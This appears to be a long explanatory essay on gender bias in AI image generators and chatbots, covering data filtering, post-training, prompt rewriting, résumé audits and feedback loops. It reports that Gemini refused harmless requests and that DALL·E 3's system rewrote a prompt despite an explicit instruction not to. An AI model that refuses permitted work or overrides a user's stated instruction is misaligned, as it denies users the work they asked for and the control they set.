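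A chatbot can also guess a user's gender without a name or a label. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B could guess people's gender from their chat histories with personal details removed. The model tended to treat technical topics as a sign that the user was a man, and it mistook half of the women for men. If a chatbot adjusted its advice to such guesses, it might give the higher salary figure to a woman who asked mostly about programming and the lower one to a man who asked about childcare.

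### Whether these users stand for society

The requests on CivitAI show that many people want sexualised pictures of young women, but they do not show how common that wish is in the wider public. The site had about 3 million registered users in November 2024. Even if a different person had posted each of the 4,847 paid requests, the requesters would make up less than 0.2% of registered users. Users who share pictures publicly may also differ from those who keep theirs private.

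The share of pictures above the lowest rating rose from 41% to 80% in two years. People's desires don't change that fast, so the rise is evidence against treating the site as a sample of society. More likely, the site changed in ways that would raise the share even if nobody's tastes had changed. Earlier research that Wagner and Cetinic cite found that explicit pictures attracted more engagement there, which would encourage people to post more of them. Users who disliked them may have left, and people looking for them may have joined.

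Wagner and Cetinic describe the site as increasingly dominated by male interests. That seems plausible, but they, like Asadchy and Schich, have no record of users' gender. Software couldn't reliably infer it from what people write. If it made the same mistakes as the model in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, it would count many technically minded women as men and overstate the share of male users.

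The advice about jobs probably has a broader source. The 500 adults Born and colleagues surveyed weren't perfectly representative of the United States, but the researchers didn't recruit them from a community devoted to making pictures of women. The models' priorities matched the adults' associations fairly well. So there is stronger evidence that language models reflect widespread beliefs about women's and men's roles than that image generators reflect widespread desires.

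ChatGPT's logs cover a larger public, since it had hundreds of millions of users in 2024. Eloundou and colleagues chose nine areas by hand, including education, employment, health and travel, and sorted requests into them. None of the areas was sexual, but about 70% of the requests fell outside them. CivitAI also accepts many requests that ChatGPT refuses under its rules, which gives people who want explicit pictures a reason to go there. What users ask for on each service therefore depends partly on what the company allows.

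## What developers select and change

Companies apply their rules about sexual pictures to training data as well as to users' requests. Developers can also change the output by post-training the model, rewriting the user's prompt, or blocking a finished picture.

### Filtering the training pictures

DALL·E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) explains how OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures before training. The company set its filters to miss as few of these as possible, accepting that they would also remove many harmless ones. The filters removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

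To see what the filters did, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on all the pictures and one on the filtered set. The filtered copy produced fewer explicit pictures, as OpenAI intended, but it also produced fewer pictures of women for some prompts. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced more men than women, and the filtered copy produced almost only men.

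The studies of LAION and Stable Diffusion compared finished models with their data. OpenAI changed the data, retrained the model and saw the output change, which is much better evidence of a cause. A company's selection of web pictures can evidently make a generator's output more male than it would have been with the original set. But OpenAI didn't publish counts of the women and men in the pictures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

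The filters cut mentions of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that web pictures show women in sexualised contexts more often, which would be a bias in the culture, and that its own filtering software might also be biased. Both reductions look small next to the change for chief executives. If captions had mentioned women and men equally often before filtering, women would still have had 86 / (86 + 94) ≈ 48% of the mentions afterwards. The filters may have removed pictures of women more from some subjects than from others, or the model may have exaggerated a small change.

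OpenAI corrected the problem by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Its example is a collection of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, but counting every dog twice restores the balance. To do this without choosing the categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full collection or the filtered one, and set

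weight = *P*(full collection | picture) / *P*(filtered collection | picture)

A picture that the classifier assigns to the full collection with 80% probability gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so pictures that resemble the removed ones count for more. With these weights, mentions of both words came within 1% of their original frequency, and further training brought the filtered model much closer to the unfiltered one. The target was the original collection, in which most chief executives were men, so OpenAI's correction made the model reflect the web more faithfully but did not balance the genders.

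According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI also replaced some of its broad filtering with narrower filters for categories such as graphic sexual images, partly because the broad filters had removed so many images of women.

Stable Diffusion's developers added a filter for adult content with version 2. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested three versions with prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures. The share of unsafe pictures fell from 20.9% in version 1.5 to 14.4% in version 2.1 and 11.3% in version XL. But the generator drew only one gender for two out of ten occupations in version 1.5, and for eight in XL. This fits OpenAI's experience, but the developers also changed the text encoder and the network. Gupta and Brown also found almost the same share of men before the filter (version 1.5) and after it (version 2.1), so the filter probably wasn't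 the main cause of the increase in single-gender occupations.

### What post-training changes

Gadhia and colleagues compared OLMo 3 before and after post-training and found that post-training made women more common in its stories. Their comparison isolates the effect of post-training better than any audit of a finished model can. The last stage of post-training rewards answers that software can check for correctness, which has no obvious connection with gender. Developers may therefore change how often women appear without intending to, though it is unclear whether that stage had an effect of its own.

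Gadhia and colleagues also ran the test with the person's gender stated. Before post-training, the stories about women varied slightly more in content than those about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. In each post-trained version, variety increased by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations for men but by at most 0.27 for women, so the stories about men became the more varied ones. A developer who only counted women would have seen the number rise but missed this change in variety.

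Some companies plan to use post-training to change who appears in their images. In its 2025 addendum on GPT-4o's image generation, OpenAI reported that women were 21% of the individuals the system drew from prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", up from 14% for DALL·E 3. The company made 20 pictures from each prompt, and for 54% of the prompts all 20 showed the same gender. It planned to add more diverse examples to the post-training data. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) report how often the safeguards fail to stop sexual, violent and hateful pictures but give no figures for gender, so they don't show whether the plan worked.

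### Rewriting the prompt

Developers can also change the prompt instead of the model. In July 2022, OpenAI introduced a technique for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique. The announcement states that OpenAI applied it "at the system level" but does not explain how it works. A New Scientist article listed in the AI Incident Database reported that DALL·E 2 seemed to be covertly adding "black" or "female" to some prompts.

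OpenAI was more open about DALL·E 3. ChatGPT expands a user's short request into a detailed description, which DALL·E 3 uses to generate the image. In an early trial, the people pictured were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to describe a wider range of people. Early versions sometimes went too far, adding people to scenes that had none or giving human features to animals and objects. OpenAI also scored several set-ups on how well the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines. The new instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second round of rewriting by another model raised it to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched the 64.0 version, partly because a second round would have made users wait longer.

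Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, could read the rewritten prompts because OpenAI's developer interface returns them. "A Doctor" became a long description of a South Asian woman in a clinic. When they added an instruction not to modify the prompt, the system rewrote it anyway, this time describing a Middle Eastern man. The woman had an expression of "gentle concern and genuine compassion", while the man had a gentle smile and "a glint of determination". Two prompts don't establish a pattern, but they show that rewriting can introduce stereotypes of its own, as OpenAI had warned.

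Hammad and Sowah made 50 pictures for each of 30 professions with DALL·E 3, Meta's Emu, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade. DALL·E 3 drew more women than men for 28 of the professions. Women were 78% of its chief executives, 82% of its surgeons and 73% of its pilots, although a survey Hammad and Sowah cite puts women at 5.8% of airline pilots. In the other three generators' pictures, at least 98% of the chief executives and at least 82% of the surgeons were men.

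The study is small, so a result of 82% from 50 pictures has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Chance can't explain a pattern found in 28 of 30 professions, but Hammad and Sowah tested DALL·E 3 in only one period and through one interface. Other measurements of the same generator differ sharply.

| Measurement of DALL·E 3 | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's early trial | Requests from selected users | Mostly women |
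| OpenAI's later test | Individuals, such as "a doctor" | 14% women |
| Hammad and Sowah | 30 professions | More women than men in 28 |

Leppälampi and colleagues also asked DALL·E 3 for pictures of workers and got few women. The early users may have asked for women more often, as Stable Diffusion's first users did. The other differences are harder to explain by the prompts. OpenAI can change the rewriting instructions at any time without retraining the model, and the developer interface may have used different instructions from ChatGPT. A figure for DALL·E 3 may therefore reflect the instructions in use that month as much as what the model learned from its training images.

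The company also added a check on finished pictures. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes made suggestive pictures, most noticeably of women, from harmless prompts such as one about a picnic. In the released version, when software flags a picture as racy, the system runs the prompt again and steers generation away from racy content. On prompts chosen to provoke the problem, this cut the rate of racy pictures to 0.7%. The model's weights could still contain the sexualised patterns, so the filtered output is poor evidence that the training data were free of them.

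### Gemini's overcorrection

Google had problems pursuing a similar aim in February 2024. About three weeks after its Gemini app began generating pictures of people, users shared results that included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complained that the app would not generate pictures of white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Google then paused the feature.

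In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the Gemini app to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for prompts where a range made no sense, such as those about particular historical groups. Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

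Raghavan doesn't specify whether the tuning changed the model's weights, its instructions or the users' prompts, and writes about ethnicity rather than gender. The episode is still relevant to gender because it is an unusually clear case of output that doesn't come from the culture's records. The pictures reflect the values of a company in 2024, since photographs of German soldiers in the 1940s would not have taught a model to draw them as Black.

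OpenAI now tests for this kind of error by checking whether pictures from prompts such as "the founding fathers" show people of the historically accurate race and gender. DALL·E 3 passed 92% of the time and GPT-4o 97%.

### Fair answers and stereotyped associations

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that stereotypes still appear in indirect tests of models that do well on direct ones. This suggests that developers haven't changed everything the models learned about gender. GPT-4 did well on three standard tests of bias. For example, when a question didn't give enough information to choose between two people, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

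The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, the reaction-time test that Caliskan and colleagues had adapted for word vectors. They gave the model a shuffled list of words and asked it to write one of two labels after each. In one run, the labels were "girl" and "boy", and the list had seven humanities or arts subjects and seven sciences. GPT-4 gave "girl" to English, humanities, music, arts, literature, biology and chemistry, and "boy" to the other seven, which included physics, engineering, maths and philosophy. The score is

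bias = (share of "girl" words that are humanities) + (share of "boy" words that are sciences) − 1

which here is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43. A perfectly stereotyped list would score 1, an even one 0 and a perfectly reversed one −1.

Across eight models and more than 33,000 prompts, Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 topics, which covered gender, race, religion and health. In one test of decisions, GPT-4 had to invent profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then assign one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop, although it rejects the statement that women are bad at managing people. Across all topics, a one-point rise in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group by about 2.7.

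One objection is that the word test forces a choice. A person who thinks girls and boys are equally suited to physics might still produce the stereotyped list, because matching words to labels seems to be the point. GPT-4 was fairer when asked about a female student alone, recommending science 91% of the time and humanities every time, but real requests often involve choosing between people. Bai and colleagues also accept that a model must learn stereotypes in order to recognise them. So the word test mostly measures what a model has learned, and the workshop test is better evidence that stereotypes affect its choices.

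The study tested only models that had already been through post-training, so it can't show that the associations survived from the original text. Bai and colleagues suggest that post-training could have strengthened some of them, because it often relies on people's choices between two answers. Yahia and colleagues' experiments inside OLMo 2 are better evidence that associations survive, because they compared the same network before and after post-training.

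Step-by-step reasoning before answering can also weaken the associations in some newer models. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 of the stereotypes, with and without this reasoning. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, against 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first. The link between gender and careers was among those that weakened most. But scores barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.52 to 0.49) or Llama 3.3 (0.46 both times).

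The Claude result is more informative than the other large drop, which compares two different models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Claude's weights stayed the same, so the associations were presumably still there when the stereotyped answers became rarer. Reasoning didn't similarly weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative tone of the word "cause". This suggests that the models had learned to avoid stereotypes in particular, probably in post-training.

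### Résumés that score higher under a woman's name

Résumé experiments give a model the same qualifications under different names. Many show a preference for women, which a model that simply reflected workplace stereotypes would not have. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* describes a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, who had ten models assess real, anonymised résumés for jobs in healthcare, finance and construction. Seven of the models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. Changing the content of the résumés made little difference to the bias, so the models seem to have responded to gender itself.

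*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments from 2025. An and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. Karvonen and Marks added realistic details about the hiring context and found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of women and Black candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias didn't prevent these gaps. In Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT also scored young women above young men, though it scored older men highest.

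Keita and colleagues' own experiment found the opposite. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek and Llama, estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o mini as a recruiter, the gap was $899.

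The versions also differed in wording. The women's résumés had words such as "understanding" and "people manager", while the men's had "technical" and "technical lead". The researchers therefore kept the wording constant and tested 300 résumés on four of the models. A male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate significantly in three models when they acted as the recruiter, but in only one when they acted as the senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. The masculine wording raised the estimate in every case.

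The two sets of results may be compatible, because the models were given different tasks. Deciding whom to interview is a judgement about what should happen, and post-training may have taught models to avoid discriminating against women in such judgements. Estimating a salary is closer to a prediction, and men do earn more on average. Born and colleagues also found that models suggested higher pay for men. This explanation would fit Xiang's distinction between prediction and decision, but nobody has tested it by giving the same models both tasks for the same candidates, before and after post-training.

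Post-training may not be the only source of the preference for women either. Before post-training, OLMo 3 already described women slightly more favourably than men, by 0.20 standard deviations on a measure of how respectfully a text portrays someone. Post-training made the descriptions less favourable overall, but the drop was smaller for women. Some of the preference for women in hiring scores could therefore come from the culture's writing, which also contains stereotypes about who does which job.

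### Equal shares, real proportions or the user's choice

Developers and researchers disagree about what a correction should aim for. In 2022, OpenAI said it wanted DALL·E 2 to reflect "the diversity of the world's population". Images of firefighters that met this aim would show a much higher share of women than the profession has, since few of the world's firefighters are women. By 2025, the company denied that its data implied a single correct balance.

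The best argument for showing men and women equally often is that a user who doesn't specify gender is asking for a picture, not a forecast, and has given no reason to prefer either gender. Equal shares also avoid turning past discrimination into a default. They make a difference to individual users, who see only a few pictures. If 5.8% of a generator's pictures of pilots showed women, about 79% of people who asked for four pictures would see only men. With equal shares, about 6% would. The drawback is that anyone who treats the pictures as information about the profession will badly overestimate how many pilots are women.

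The case for real proportions is that a generator matching official statistics doesn't mislead people about the world, and outsiders can check it against published figures. This leaves a company less room to impose its own view of how society should look. But someone must still choose which country and year to match. Hammad and Sowah found that Meta's generator put Pakistani flags in 86% of its pictures of politicians when they used a Pakistani phone number, and Ghanaian flags when they used a Ghanaian one. OpenAI also hopes to adapt vague prompts to the user's location. Local proportions would be more accurate for each user, but users in countries where women hold fewer roles would see women in fewer roles.

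One advantage of leaving the choice to users is that only they know what the picture is for. Someone who types "a nurse" may be designing a poster to recruit men or illustrating a novel set in 1950. OpenAI points out that users can state a gender or change their settings. An app could also ask. User choice handles historical scenes better than any fixed ratio, and it makes visible a decision that hidden rewriting conceals. But many users won't bother to choose, so the developer still needs a default. Smith and colleagues make a related complaint that adding demographic words to prompts shifts the burden of fairness to users and leaves the model's associations unchanged.

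The three positions suit different requests, so they conflict less than they seem to. Few people would want equal numbers of men and women in a picture of the founding fathers, or a classroom poster about careers that matches the workforce's gender proportions. The hard cases are the short, vague prompts that make up most audits, because their purpose is unknown.

A developer who has chosen a target must still decide how far from it a model can be before it fails. Smith and colleagues found that most research measures the distance from an ideal without setting such a limit. A stricter limit also requires more testing. When the share of women in a generator's pictures is near half, measuring it to within five percentage points takes almost 400 pictures per prompt, about eight times as many as Hammad and Sowah made for each profession.

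## Whether generated output changes people and later models

Generators might change the society they reflect. People who see generated pictures could start to imagine managers or nurses differently, and some generated output will be online when companies collect data for their next models. If either effect is large, some of the stereotypes that later models learn from society will have come from earlier models.

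### Pictures of financial managers

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested the effect on viewers. They asked Stable Diffusion for "A color photo of a financial manager, headshot, high-quality". White men made up 85% of the results, although men of all races are only 44.3% of financial managers in the United States. The experiment, with 100 participants, had three stages:

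1. In each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six people (a White, an Asian and a Black man, and a White, an Asian and a Black woman) and clicked on the one most likely to be a financial manager.
2. They looked at the generated managers, three at a time, for 1.5 seconds. A control group looked at abstract patterns instead.
3. They repeated the first stage.

The table gives each group's share of clicks. The rows for all men and all women are sums of the published figures.

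| Person chosen | Before generated pictures | After generated pictures | Controls, before | Controls, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White women | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| All men | 53.7% | 58.4% | 49.2% | 47.8% |
| All women | 46.3% | 41.6% | 50.8% | 52.2% |

Choices of White men rose by about 6 points among people who saw the generated managers and fell by about 1 point in the control group. That difference is a moderate effect (0.46 standard deviations), but the sample was small and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 13 points.

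The main measure mixes race with gender. Men as a whole gained 4.7 points, so gender seems to be part of the effect, but Glickman and Sharot don't report a test of that total. White women lost only half a point. Asian women lost the most, falling from 20.2% to 17.1%.

The percentages also aren't estimates of how many managers are White men. Someone who thought White men were the largest of the six groups could reasonably click the White man every time. Participants knew the pictures showed AI-generated financial managers, then answered the same question as before, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. A follow-up with a slightly different task gave similar results, which makes chance a less likely explanation but may not rule out such guessing. Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the effect lasts.

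### Whether the label "AI" matters

Many people see generated pictures in advertisements or on social media without knowing where they came from. Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments suggests that not knowing the source could weaken the effect. Participants judged whether 12 faces looked, on average, more sad or more happy. After each answer they saw another answer, from either an AI model that leaned towards "sad" or other people. The researchers sometimes misstated the source. The table shows how far participants' own first answers moved towards "sad", in percentage points.

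| Real source of the answers | Participants believed it was AI | Participants believed it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| People | 2.5 | 0.9 (not significant) |

Participants learned more bias from the AI model partly because its answers were more biased and partly because they thought it was an AI. However, the task, which involved faces, had a correct answer, and people may not treat a picture in an advertisement as an answer to a question.

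AI can also make people more accurate. When participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, practice with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Less skewed pictures of managers might similarly improve people's guesses, but the experiment with Stable Diffusion didn't include any. It also can't show what happens when a generator reverses the stereotype, as DALL·E 3 did in Hammad and Sowah's pictures of chief executives.

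### What image search can add

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with search results, using a nationally representative sample of 423 Americans. People in one group each looked up 22 of 54 occupations on Google Images and uploaded a picture of each. A second group did the same with descriptions from Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Everyone then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The team later ran a similar experiment on age with 459 people.

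On average, people who had searched for pictures gave ratings 0.06 further from zero than the controls did. If a rating is read as a share of workers, that is only 3 percentage points. Ratings for some jobs differed much more. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 among people who searched for text and −0.62 among those who searched for pictures.

Searching for text made no detectable difference. The average ratings of the text group and the controls differed by only 0.001, though the test could rule out only differences of 0.11 or more, nearly twice the effect of pictures. This is likely partly because news text often leaves gender out. But even when a description did mention gender, people who uploaded it gave ratings closer to zero (0.35 away) than people who uploaded a gendered picture (0.41 away). This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between randomly assigned groups because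 participants chose what to upload.

The researchers also gave participants an Implicit Association Test, which measured how readily they linked men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group scored higher than the controls immediately and three days later, but not significantly higher than the text group. Psychologists dispute how reliable the test is, and Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive. Participants' ratings of the jobs are better evidence, but the researchers collected them only during the search task, so they don't show whether the change lasted.

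These results make it more plausible that generated pictures affect viewers, because people can't avoid seeing an apparent gender in either a search result or a generated picture. The results can't show how large that effect is. A search returns about 100 pictures to choose from, many of them photographs of real people, so viewers can reasonably treat them as evidence about who does a job. A generated picture isn't evidence that the person in it exists, and viewers who know this might discount it. But many generators are more skewed than the search results were. For the 685 occupations that could be matched to census figures, Google's pictures were on average about 57% male, compared with 54% in the census. A generator that draws nearly every engineer as a man shows its users a much more skewed set.

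The finding about text doesn't carry over to chatbots either, because their stories usually reveal a character's gender, unlike much news text.

### Johan and Johanna

People also bring gender bias to the system. In 2026, researchers at the University of Limerick had 189 people do office tasks in virtual reality with several AI assistants, then divide real money between themselves and each assistant. The study appeared in *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* (Landymore, 2026, *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents*). The assistants included a text chatbot, a desk robot and a human-like avatar, either a man called Johan or a woman called Johanna. All ran on the same language model.

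Participants gave Johanna significantly less than Johan. *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds* (Tilo, 2026) quotes the paper as finding this among both women and men. Participants also rated Johanna as less human-like, but their ratings of trust and credit didn't differ significantly. In interviews, they said they had no preference for a male or female assistant.

The gap is probably larger than the news reports suggest. Tilo writes that Johanna received 10.25% less than Johan, while Bhutia, in *AI Gender Bias*, writes that Johan received 10.25% more than Johanna. Neither claim fits the amounts Loupia (2026) gives in *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d’argent en moins*. Participants had 4 Swiss francs to divide and gave Johanna 42 centimes less than Johan. If 42 centimes were 10.25% of Johan's pay, Johan would have received 4.10 francs, which is more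 than the total. The percentage must therefore be a share of the 4 francs. If Johan received half the money, Johanna's pay was 21% lower.

The model was identical, so the difference came from how participants responded to the avatars. But the avatars may have differed in more than gender. Participants gave both avatars more than the desk robot, which suggests that they reward assistants for seeming human, and Johanna seemed less human than Johan. That could itself be gender bias, or the designers may have made a less convincing female avatar. Testing several male and female avatars would help separate these explanations.

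An experiment without avatars avoids this problem. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating the other but both do better if neither cheats. The partners differed only in their labels, such as "AI" or "human" and "male" or "female". Participants exploited partners labelled as female AI more than those labelled as human women, and distrusted partners labelled as male AI more than those labelled as human men. People therefore seem to apply gender stereotypes to software too, sometimes at least as strongly as to humans.

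The bias doesn't appear in every situation. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) found no strong preference for male or female managers at first, but participants became more sceptical of female AI managers after the managers handed out awards.

Such reactions could also affect later models, because developers often use people's choices between answers in post-training. But participants in the Limerick experiment trusted Johan and Johanna about equally, so a company that collected only trust ratings would have missed the bias in pay.

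### When output becomes training data

Generated pictures and text can influence later models without changing anyone's mind. People post them online, and a company may collect them along with human work as training data. This feedback increases a gender skew only if models already exaggerate it, so the result depends on how they exaggerate it and how much new human work goes into each training set.

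Suppose that men are 60% of the engineers in pictures made by people, and that every training set after the first is half new pictures made by people and half output from the previous model. The table shows how three hypothetical generators would behave under these assumptions.

| Share of men in the output | Copies its data | Adds 10 percentage points | Doubles the distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
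| First model | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Second model | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| Third model | 60% | 77.5% | 90% |
| Fourth model | 60% | 78.8% | 100% |
| Eventually | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The two generators that exaggerate gender bias start out identical, but with repeated retraining one settles at 80% men and the other stops producing images of women. Measuring amplification in a single model therefore doesn't show where retraining would lead.

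For the generator that adds a fixed amount, the final share of men in the training data is

*h* + *sk* / (1 − *s*)

where *h* is the share of men in new human pictures, *s* is the fraction of the training set that is generated, and *k* is the number of points the model adds. Here that is 60 + (0.5 × 10) / 0.5 = 70%, and the model adds another 10 points in its output. The formula holds as long as the output stays below 100%.

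For a generator that multiplies the distance from an even split by *a*, the skew settles below the maximum if *s* × *a* is well below 1. In the table, *s* × *a* is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is too high. If only a tenth of each training set were generated, the two exaggerating generators would settle at about 71% and 72.5% men, barely above the first model's 70%, because new human pictures would keep pulling the proportions back.

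Even a model that copies its data can drift by chance if it gets no new pictures made by people. If each model learned only from 100 pictures made by the previous one, the share of men would typically move by about 5 percentage points in one round and 15 over ten. With a million pictures, the drift over ten rounds would be less than a fifth of a point.

Feedback can also reduce skew. If developers adjusted the generator to draw equal numbers of women and men, its output would lower the share of men in the training data from 60% to 55%. But all these calculations assume that the human-made pictures stay the same. If generated pictures of managers changed whom people imagined, photographed and cast as managers, *h* would change too.

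Captions could make the effect stronger than a count of pictures suggests. In the training sample for Stable Diffusion, women were about 9% of the mechanics whose captions didn't mention gender. If users posted an equal number of generated mechanics, 1% of them women, with the prompt "a mechanic" as the caption, women's share of this group would fall to about 5%. A later model would learn from those captions what a mechanic looks like when gender isn't specified.

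### Why a model might exaggerate

Glickman and Sharot did one round of such training in their experiment on faces. Fifty people had called 53% of the sets of faces "more sad", when the correct figure was 50%. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers called 65% of new sets "more sad". Another group of people saw the same kind of answers that the network was trained on, then judged new faces. They said "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group.

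The researchers then varied how informative the answers were. A network trained on answers that were accurate except for a 3-point lean towards "sad" reproduced that lean exactly. A network trained on random answers with the same lean labelled every face "sad". If the faces give no clue to the answer, the best prediction is always the more common one.

That explains how software that must give a single best answer can turn a small bias into a total one. An image generator samples at random instead, so if captions gave no clue to gender, a well-trained generator would show men and women in the same proportions as its training data. The result is more relevant to a language model that always chooses the most probable word, and to software that labels or captions pictures for a training set.

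### Looking for feedback on the real web

These findings come from calculations and a laboratory task, and feedback on the web is harder to observe. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate of 15 billion AI-generated images online, enough to change a collection the size of LAION-5B. But the estimate doesn't show how many of those images companies collect or filter out.

Successive models show no steady increase in skew. In Gupta and Brown's audit of Stable Diffusion, the share of men was higher in version XL than in version 1.5, but lowest in version 3 Medium. This is weak evidence against feedback, since the developers changed other things between versions, and those changes could hide a growing effect.

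Repeating an old measurement would help show whether generated pictures change people and later models. Guilbeault and colleagues collected Google pictures in August 2020, before image generators reached the wider public, and found more men than women for 62% of 2,986 social categories. Researchers could now repeat the same searches, have people label the faces in the same way, and separate generated pictures from photographs. If the generated pictures were more skewed than the photographs, and the photographs had not changed since 2020, a model trained on the new results would learn a stronger skew because of the generated pictures alone. If the photographs had changed too, researchers would still have to work out whether generated pictures had influenced the people who took and published those photographs.
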